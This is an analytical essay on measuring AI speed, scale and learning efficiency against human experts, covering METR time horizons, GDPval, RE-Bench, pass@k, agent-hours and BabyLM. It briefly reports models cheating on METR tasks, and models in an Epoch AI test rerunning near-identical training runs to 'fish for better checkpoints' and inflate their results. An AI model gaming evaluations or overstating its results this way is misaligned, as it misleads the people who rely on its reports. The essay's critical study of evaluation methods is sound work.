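Suppose the specialist spends the first five minutes reading the question (δ = 5), would eventually reach 90% (λ = 90), and has a β of 0.04 per minute. The formula gives the specialist a score of 16% after 10 minutes, 50% after 25 minutes and 80% after an hour. Alder's fast mode reaches 50% in two minutes and gets no better, so it is about 12 times faster for a client who needs 50% accuracy but can't serve one who needs 80%.

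A single speed ratio means little unless the quality of the work is also stated. The tester can fix the quality and compare times, or fix several time limits and compare scores. The second method is usually easier, and it also shows whether the system scores higher at some time limits and humans at others.

### Is speed part of intelligence?

The two frameworks based on human mental abilities disagree about speed. *A Definition of AGI* gives one point to each of ten speed subtests. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned three points, for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and none for the other seven subtests, which include spotting a target in a picture, reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. One sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. According to the paper, GPT-4 mostly lacked the abilities these tasks need, while GPT-5 had them but was slow and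 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

Nearly all of the ten subtests are speed tests in Gulliksen's sense, so a system could get full marks on them and still spend a month on a hard problem.

Burnell and colleagues keep speed separate from their ten faculties but argue that it still matters. A self-driving car, for example, has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it. They also accept that speed is partly mental, since a solver who has a better strategy, or sees a connection to something they already know, will finish sooner.

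Psychologists have reason to count speed as an ability in people, because faster people tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. One measure of speed is *inspection time*, how long someone has to see two lines to tell which is longer. Grudnik and Kranzler's 2001 meta-analysis found a correlation of about −0.3 between inspection time and intelligence, or about −0.5 after statistical corrections. There is little reason to expect the same link in machines, since moving a model to faster chips cuts its response time without changing its answers. Reporting speed separately, as Burnell and colleagues do, therefore seems better for AI, even if *A Definition of AGI* is closer to the theory of human intelligence.

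Neither framework rewards a system for being faster than people. In *A Definition of AGI*, a system earns its point for reading speed by matching an average educated adult. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review put adults' silent reading at about 240 words a minute, so a 100,000-word novel takes roughly seven hours. A system that read it in one minute with full comprehension would be about 400 times faster but get the same point as one that needed seven hours. Burnell and colleagues say evaluators can compare speed with a human baseline, but don't give a scoring rule. If an evaluator used percentiles, as Burnell and colleagues do for the faculties, extra speed would stop counting once a system was faster than everyone in the sample. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test rewards extra speed, but its score combines speed with learning.

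### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known AI measurement in hours and minutes, is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so the metric doesn't measure how fast the AI works.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with an average of about five years' experience, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. In an example from a review on the blog emptysqua.re, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a Python program by making it run on a graphics processor.

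An AI agent then tries each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%), and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which P is 0.8, which requires (t/H)^b to equal 1/4.

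Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes a May 2026 METR risk report, which put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. A single curve through both points has a *b* of 2/3 and implies the following.

| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

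The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. But the table shows why "can do 12-hour tasks" is a misleading summary for anyone who needs reliable work.

These numbers don't measure how long the AI takes. Two agents can have the same horizon even if one finishes tasks that take humans 12 hours in 20 minutes and the other needs ten hours. METR says that agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have to look up less. It doesn't give an exact figure because the time varies so much with the company running the model and the agent's setup. This is well below Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times.

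Many short tasks don't count as one long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

#### The figures for 2026

Horizons have grown quickly enough to become hard to measure. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for its predecessor. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and the human times for many of the longest were guesses. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

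Cheating can matter more than the shortage of long tasks. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

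Astra does far worse when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put its 50% horizon under that condition at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were different from METR's, so the size of the gap isn't exact, but the speed–accuracy trade-off looks very large. A tester therefore can't combine the latency of Astra's instant answers with the quality of its slower ones.

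#### How far to trust a horizon

The human times are probably the weakest part. METR thinks they are too long for an expert already familiar with a project, because the people it hires come to each task with little context. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or freelancer two hours. But METR counts only the people who succeeded. If one person finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after eight, METR records it as a two-hour task, which seems too short.

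ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much this matters. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look half as long as it is will halve every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more of METR's data.

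The curve also causes problems. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In January, METR (2026) had warned that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. An agent that improves on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and end up with a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at anything. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. It also fits four growth curves to METR's data about equally well, though their forecasts differ greatly.

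Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems instead of assuming its form. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

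For a claim about many knowledge domains, the choice of tasks is a bigger limitation than any of this. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and security problems that a computer can mark. METR has found similar growth in other domains but very different time horizons. The November update added tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task in a year.

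Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to extrapolate the METR-style horizons from general capability scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR's caveats would lead us to expect a gap in this direction, because real work is messier than the test.

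### GDPval and "100 times faster"

One of the most quoted figures for AI speed comes from *GDPval*, a 2025 benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A typical task is to produce a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the occupation then compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. On the public set of 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

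OpenAI said that the leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. The figure covers only the time and price of running the model. It leaves out the time people spend overseeing the work, asking for changes and fitting the result into the rest of the job. OpenAI stated this limit, but people who quote the figure often omit it. The figure also includes the model's failures, which were more than half the answers.

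The paper has a second calculation that takes checking into account. Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the result is good enough, and *H* is the time the professional would need without AI. *H* averaged about 404 minutes and *R* about 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professionals, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes, and its *w* was about 39%. That gives 360 minutes in place of 404.

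In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 70.9% of tasks, at more than 11 times their speed. The same formula gives the change in how much time a user could save, if reviewing takes as long as before.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed advantage before checking | 90 times | 11 times |
| Work as good as the professional's, or better | 39% | 71% |
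| Expected time with checking and redoing | 360 minutes | 263 minutes |
| Speed advantage after checking | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |

GPT-5.2 is about eight times slower than GPT-5 by OpenAI's own measure, but it saves the user more time. If someone spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a perfect model that answered instantly would be only 3.7 times faster than the professional. Past a certain point, saving more time requires making the work easier to check, or reliable enough that people check less of it.

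### How the winner changes with the time allowed

In the invented example, Alder is ahead of the specialist for the first 25 minutes and behind afterwards. METR found a real case of this in *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), which compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended problems in AI research, such as making a program run faster. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

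With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best one, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they made much less use of what they learned along the way. Whether the agents looked superhuman therefore depended on the time limit, and a test at only two hours or only 32 would have been misleading.

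Those agents used models from 2024, and today's are far better at long tasks. METR's newer comparison measures effort in money instead of time. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that people need roughly 16 hours to speed up training by another 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500, according to The Decoder. Six AI models started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. Human contributors would be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000, but the models made only small contributions.

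METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The contest is also a hard test, because people had already found most of the easy improvements. But the result suggests that newer models can also make quick early gains and then plateau. A tester should therefore plot scores against time or cost, up to the largest budget the claim covers.

### From a fast step to a fast project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up part of a computation gives limited benefits, because the rest still takes as long as before. *Amdahl's law* puts this as a formula. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

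1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a 100-day project in which AI does 90 days' worth of work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other ten days stay the same, and the project takes 10.9 days. It is about 9 times faster, not 100.

A faster model would barely help, because even at 1,000 times human speed the project would take just over ten days, and no speed could bring it below ten. Halving the other work to five days would help much more and make the project about 17 times faster. If people instead needed five extra days to check the AI's work, the project would take 15.9 days and be only 6.3 times faster. Amodei makes the same point when he warns that the physical world may slow a powerful AI down. In that case, experiments and construction are the part that doesn't speed up.

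The law assumes that the job stays the same and that its parts happen one after the other. But a system might make an experiment unnecessary, or prepare the next step while people review the last one. So the law is best for checking claims about an existing way of working, and it may underestimate the speedup after people reorganize the work.

Timing the whole job is a much better measure of speed than people's impressions. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for about half of the tasks, chosen at random. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the mistaken impressions are a reason to distrust surveys about speed.

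METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's final result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times faster. The design is good because everyone does the same task and the quality of the result is fixed. But the pilot compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either is than working without AI. It also counts only the hours people spent actively working, so the project took longer if they had to wait while the model or the program ran.

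AI research is the largest project anyone has tried to time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. A few weeks earlier, Clark's figure for Anthropic was almost ten times as much code.

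Amdahl's law shows only that the two figures are compatible. If writing code became ten times faster and nothing else changed, the whole process would be twice as fast if coding had been about 56% of the work. But more code isn't the same as faster coding, because people write more code when it takes less effort, and progress on capability tests also depends on computing power and staff. Outsiders can't do much better for now, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

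## Measuring scale

Alder answers 40 times as many questions a day as the firm because 2,000 copies of it run side by side. When its makers talk about superhuman scale, they may mean those copies, or they may mean that Alder tries a hard question hundreds of times, serves many fields at once, or uses a huge amount of computing power. These kinds of scale need different units, and the Navier–Stokes run scores very differently on each.

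| Quantity | Unit | Navier–Stokes run |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Agents running at the same moment | About 10,000 |
| Attempts | Separate tries at the same task | Several groups, number unpublished |
| Domains covered at once | Fields in which quality reaches a stated level over the same period | 1 |
| Computing used | Hours on a named chip, or total operations | Unpublished |

The number of copies means little without their speed, because the same chips can serve a few agents quickly or many agents slowly. Artificial Analysis therefore measures agents per megawatt, which is how many agents a system can support at once for each megawatt it draws, provided that each agent starts responding within a set time and writes at a set speed. At 400 agents per megawatt, a 50-megawatt data centre could run 20,000 agents.

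A system's capacity is easy to double-count when it covers several domains at once. Alder can finish 16,000 tax answers or 16,000 contract answers in a day, but not both. If questions arrive equally from the six fields in which it reaches specialist level, it finishes about 2,700 a day in each, while the firm's five specialists in that field together finish 40. The Navier–Stokes agents covered only one field, which is too few for a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

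Chip-hours are the easiest measure of computing to record, but the tester has to name the chip, since a new chip can do in one hour what takes an old one several. Dollar cost is easier to understand but depends on prices and discounts. A count of operations avoids both problems, though companies rarely publish one.

### Agent-hours

An *agent-hour* is one agent running for one hour. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 440 working years.

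Even as a count of hours, this total is rough. OpenAI says only that the successful group had "on the order of 10,000" agents at once, and it moved agents over from other problems partway through. If the average was 5,000, the total is 220 years. The total also leaves out the Euler run (about 5,000 agent-hours), whose result OpenAI gave to the Navier–Stokes agents, and the hours of the OpenAI mathematicians who, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, directed the agents.

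The agents' output gives a partial check. If 10,000 agents produced all 130 billion tokens, each wrote about 41 tokens per second for the whole 88 hours, which is a plausible speed for a large model that rarely pauses. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, about one per agent every 20 minutes.

Tokens can also be converted into human time, but the result is very different. A person typing 0.9 tokens per second would need about 20,000 working years to type the run's 130 billion tokens. The same run can therefore be reported as 88 hours, 440 years or 20,000 years, depending on the unit, and none of these is the time that mathematicians would have needed.

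Cost is a little more informative. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that, at GPT-6 Astra's public price, the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent-hour. OpenAI used a different model and doesn't pay its own retail prices, but the figure is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that its executives gave reporters.

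#### From agent-hours to a mathematician's hours

To convert agent-hours into human hours, we would need to know how much an agent gets done in an hour compared with a mathematician. A tester could estimate this by giving single agents unpublished results of the same kind, for which mathematicians had recorded their time. An agent might get much more or much less done in an hour than a mathematician, and the ratio probably varies with the type of problem.

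We would also need to know how much of the work was duplicated. If 10,000 agents all try the obvious approach first, they do the same work 10,000 times. Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) allows for duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power between 0 and 1. If one agent working alone gets as much done per hour as one mathematician working alone, the run represents the following amounts of unduplicated work.

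| Power | 10,000 agents are worth | Working years in 88 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 10,000 mathematicians | 440 |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.4 |

Nobody has published the right power for a run like this. A developer could estimate it by giving the same problems to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and comparing how long they took. OpenAI tried to limit duplication by steering groups towards different approaches, so a power of 0.5 may be too pessimistic.

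Even with both numbers, the conversion would treat all hours as interchangeable. A mathematician who spends ten years on a problem can use in the tenth year what they learned in the first nine, while no agent in this run had worked on the problem for longer than 88 hours. The agents also started from published human work. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the proof only after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using, which OpenAI denies. An open problem also has no human solution time to compare with. Perhaps typical mathematicians would have solved this one with 440 years of work, or perhaps no amount of work would have been enough.

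The claim that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours is defensible. Describing this as "440 years of mathematics in four days" assumes that an agent does as much mathematics in an hour as a human mathematician, which nobody has measured.

### Repeated attempts

A system that can run many copies can also try the same task many times. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. A system that fails 95% of its tries can therefore appear to succeed almost every time if only its best try is counted.

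Evaluators call this measure *pass@k*, which RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* defines as the probability that at least one of *k* samples solves the problem. If a tester makes ten tries and uses the share that succeeded as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, the estimate is biased. With a true success rate of 5%, the real pass@10 is 40%, but this method gives 28% on average, mainly because all ten tries fail about 60% of the time, which makes the estimate zero. A better method is to make more than *k* tries and calculate how often a random *k* of them would include a success. If one of 20 tries succeeds, a random ten include it half the time, so the estimated pass@10 is 50%.

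The larger problem is independence. Here are three systems that each succeed on 5% of single tries, averaged over a set of problems.

| Where the successes come from | At least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| A 5% chance on every problem | 99% of problems |
| A 20% chance on a quarter of the problems, none on the rest | 25% |
| Certain success on one problem in 20, none on the rest | 5% |

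A single average can't distinguish these systems. Real systems are usually somewhere in between, like GPT-5 on METR's longer tasks, where it always succeeded on some and always failed on others. A tester who wants to make a claim about 100 tries has to run 100 tries, at least on a sample of the problems.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer. A hundred tries with a 5% success rate produce about five right answers and 95 wrong ones, and a user who picks one at random is still right only 5% of the time. A checker that accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones would accept five right answers and 9.5 wrong ones on average, so only about a third of the answers it accepts would be right. If it accepted only 1% of the wrong ones, that share would rise to 84%. Taking the most common answer can work without a checker, but only if the wrong answers differ from one another more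 than the right ones do.

Mathematics suits big groups of agents in large part because Lean can check a proof no matter how many failed attempts came before it. A tax opinion has no such checker, so a reviewer has to spend half an hour on each answer, which limits how many attempts are worth making. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the firm's reviewers 50 hours of reading for each question.

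#### 372 out of how many?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The number of manuscripts is the least useful figure here, since there are almost two for every problem. The most important figure is the number of problems the model was given. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it was given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each.

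The model made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%. Without knowing how many problems it tried, a reader couldn't distinguish it from a model that succeeds on nearly every problem, or from one that succeeds on one in a thousand and tried 372,000.

Solutions or progress on 372 problems is an enormous contribution to mathematics as a whole. No mathematician could match it, because spending even one week on each of the 4,000 problems would take 77 years. The 9% rate matters more to a researcher with one particular problem, though it may mislead if that problem is harder than most on the list. "Solutions or progress" combines finished answers with partial ones, which a tester should count separately.

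The rate is easier to interpret because OpenAI used one prompt per problem rather than reporting the best of 100 tries. One prompt can still start a long search, though. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

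### A claim that fixes speed and scale together

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the few definitions that sets speed, copies and computing at the same time. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines a *superhuman coder* as an AI system that meets these conditions inside an AI company:

- Using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
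- On average, each agent completes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- The agents can handle coding tasks in any of the company's researchers' areas of expertise.

Under the definition, agents are 30 times as fast if they complete the tasks in a thirtieth of the time, whether or not they write or think 30 times as fast. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

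A company with 200 research engineers would have to be able to run 6,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Together, the agents could do as much coding as 180,000 copies of that engineer if the work divided perfectly. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole would speed up far less.

This is much better than most claims about speed and scale because it specifies the people, the work, the kind of speed and the number of copies. The 5% limit also prevents a company from passing by using all its chips for the job. Alder's makers could use the same format. With 2,000 copies for 50 specialists, Alder would pass the test for number of copies (40 for each specialist) but fail badly on speed, since each copy takes three times as long as a specialist.

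The definition still needs a rule for when a task counts as complete, because an agent could finish quickly but badly. An average over tasks can also hide slow ones. "A thirtieth of the time" is ambiguous because it could refer to working hours or calendar time. An engineer's 40-hour task takes a whole week on the calendar, so a thirtieth is 80 minutes in working hours but 5.6 hours in calendar time.

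The more serious problem is that a system could pass without improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year. If prices and staff numbers stayed the same, a company growing at that rate could go from 8 agents per engineer to 32 in a year with the same model. Laying off engineers would also reduce the number of agents it needed to pass. The ratio of agents to engineers is a reasonable way to define what a company can do, but a poor way to compare two models.

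The definition is also all or nothing. A system with 100 agents per engineer, each 15 times as fast as the best engineer, would fail it despite doing more total work than it requires. Reporting all the numbers lets readers set their own threshold.

### Ten against ten

A fair comparison is easier when both sides are small. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that.

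On Metaculus's usual scale, a point is about a 1% relative difference between the probabilities two forecasters gave the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 50%, a 20-point lead for the people would typically mean they gave it 61%, and a 0.26-point lead would mean they gave it 50.1%.

Matching the team sizes matters because averaging several forecasts usually cancels some of the errors. A test of ten bots against one forecaster would have credited the machines with a benefit that people can get too. How much averaging helps depends on how similar the errors are. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

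σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose ρ is 0.2 for people and 0.7 for bots, many of which may run on the same few models. (These correlations are invented.)

| Team size | People's error variance | Bots' error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, going from ten bots to 1,000 would barely help. The numbers would also mean that a typical bot was more accurate than a typical professional even though the teams tied, because the bots could not have matched the professionals otherwise.

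A team of ten bots and a team of ten people aren't equal in every way. A bot can query its model dozens of times and average the answers, so one bot may already amount to a small team. Picking the ten bots that did best on the questions used for the comparison would also reward luck. Still, this is a far better comparison than most for a claim about forecasting, and it's fair to conclude that the best bots have caught up with professional teams but haven't clearly passed them.

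### When more experiments don't help

Much of what people hope to get from scale depends on AI systems running experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, describes a test of whether this produces new ideas. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a technique for *post-training*, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it.

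Each model had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for AI, equivalent to running one chip for 125 days. On a generous reading, Sol's method gave 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye accounted for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models then used some of their computing to make their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). This is the problem of repeated attempts with an unreliable checker. If luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will on average look 1.5 points better than a typical one, and a larger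 budget increases this false gain by allowing more runs.

The gap also remained for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the paper containing the answer in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

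The test covers one technique and doesn't show what the models would do with 30,000 hours instead of 3,000. It also compares the models with a published success, not with a team of people who had the same budget and no knowledge of the paper. Many human research failures are never published. But the test is good evidence that spending thousands of dollars on experiments doesn't guarantee a result, even for models that do very well on general indexes.

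A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), fits the same pattern. It gave agents two research questions from papers that weren't public yet. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this with the progress agents are now making on many benchmarks where success is easy to verify.

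### How many agents the world's chips can run

Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agents that could run at once grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

The estimate combines sales figures for AI chips with an index of how well each type of chip runs models. The usual measure of a chip is how many arithmetic operations it can do per second. But to produce each new token, a model has to read huge amounts of data from memory, and large models are spread over many chips that have to exchange results. A chip can therefore spend much of its time waiting for data. The index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

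A simplified example shows how the two growth rates can differ so much. Suppose the world starts with 100 old chips, and buyers add 64 new ones that each do 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Total computing rises from 100 units to 260, or 2.6-fold. For the capacity to run agents to rise 4.6-fold, each new chip has to provide about 5.6 times as much of that capacity as an old one. Most of the difference comes from better memory and communication, which someone who counted only arithmetic would miss.

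In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which currently limits chip production, to estimate how many agents could run in the next few years. They calculate how many top-end chips manufacturers could build from projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, and then how many agents those chips could run. They estimate tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, though slow construction of data centres could delay this.

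At that scale, they write, agents could easily log more hours than all US knowledge workers combined. An agent that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, so 100 million of them would log as many hours as 438 million people working full time. But as with the Navier–Stokes run, there is no known rate for converting agent-hours to human hours. In Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, no model met the standard for even one employee.

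Even with a million AIs that were each better than the best human AI researchers, it is uncertain how much faster AI would progress. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, examine this question and find that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence.

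## Comparing learning efficiency with people's

A developer has to train a model only once, even if the world's chips can run a hundred million copies of it. People can't copy what they've learned into someone else, so even a linguist's child has to learn to talk from scratch. But the number of copies doesn't show how much experience the model needed to learn, which matters a lot to anyone who brings it a new problem.

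"Learning" can mean several things. *Lifetime learning* is everything a person has learned since birth, or a model has learned in training. *Learning within a task* is what a specialist or a model learns from a few worked examples before trying a new case. *Retention* is how much of that remains a week later.

A system can be fast at familiar work and slow to learn because answering and learning are different processes. During training, each batch of text slightly changes the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the words that came next in the text more likely. The changes have to be small because a large one that suited one document could damage what the weights already do for others, so skill builds up over trillions of tokens. After training, the weights are fixed, and the model can answer in seconds. So Alder's fast mode can answer a familiar question in two minutes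 and still need 50 times as many worked examples as a specialist to master a new tax form.

Models can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which is known as *in-context learning*. This is quick, but it normally lasts only for the conversation, as reflected in GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage. It also depends on extensive earlier training. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't reliably learn in context. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

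Retention is a separate problem even when the weights do change, because new training can overwrite old skills. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, found that a model could recover its performance on familiar items and still be unable to apply the same operation to new ones. A retention test should therefore use new cases, because retesting Alder on the 500 tax forms it trained on would show only that it remembers those forms.

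### How much text each has had

Estimates of how many words children hear differ by a factor of about two. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million words by age five, when, according to several studies, children handle syntax much as adults do.

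The companies with the strongest models don't publish how much text they train on, but Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for the largest version of Llama 3.1 (2024), and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 (2025). A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 15 trillion tokens is about 110,000 times a person's 100 million words, or 150,000 times if each token is counted as a whole word. Using a five-year-old's 50 million words instead would double the ratio.

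The gap in data use between language models and children has grown. Warstadt and colleagues write that language models typically need roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, cite Chinchilla, a 2022 model that trained on about 1.4 trillion words, or well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

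Adults who read have taken in more than 100 million words. Reading for an hour a day at 240 words a minute adds about 5 million words a year, or 105 million over 20 years. This roughly halves the ratio for a well-read adult, but the model still has about 75,000 times as much text.

### Training on a child's share of text

The 150,000 figure compares two amounts of data without holding skill constant. BabyLM, which began in 2023, limits the amount of data and compares skill. Its two main English tracks are Strict-Small (up to 10 million words) and Strict (up to 100 million).

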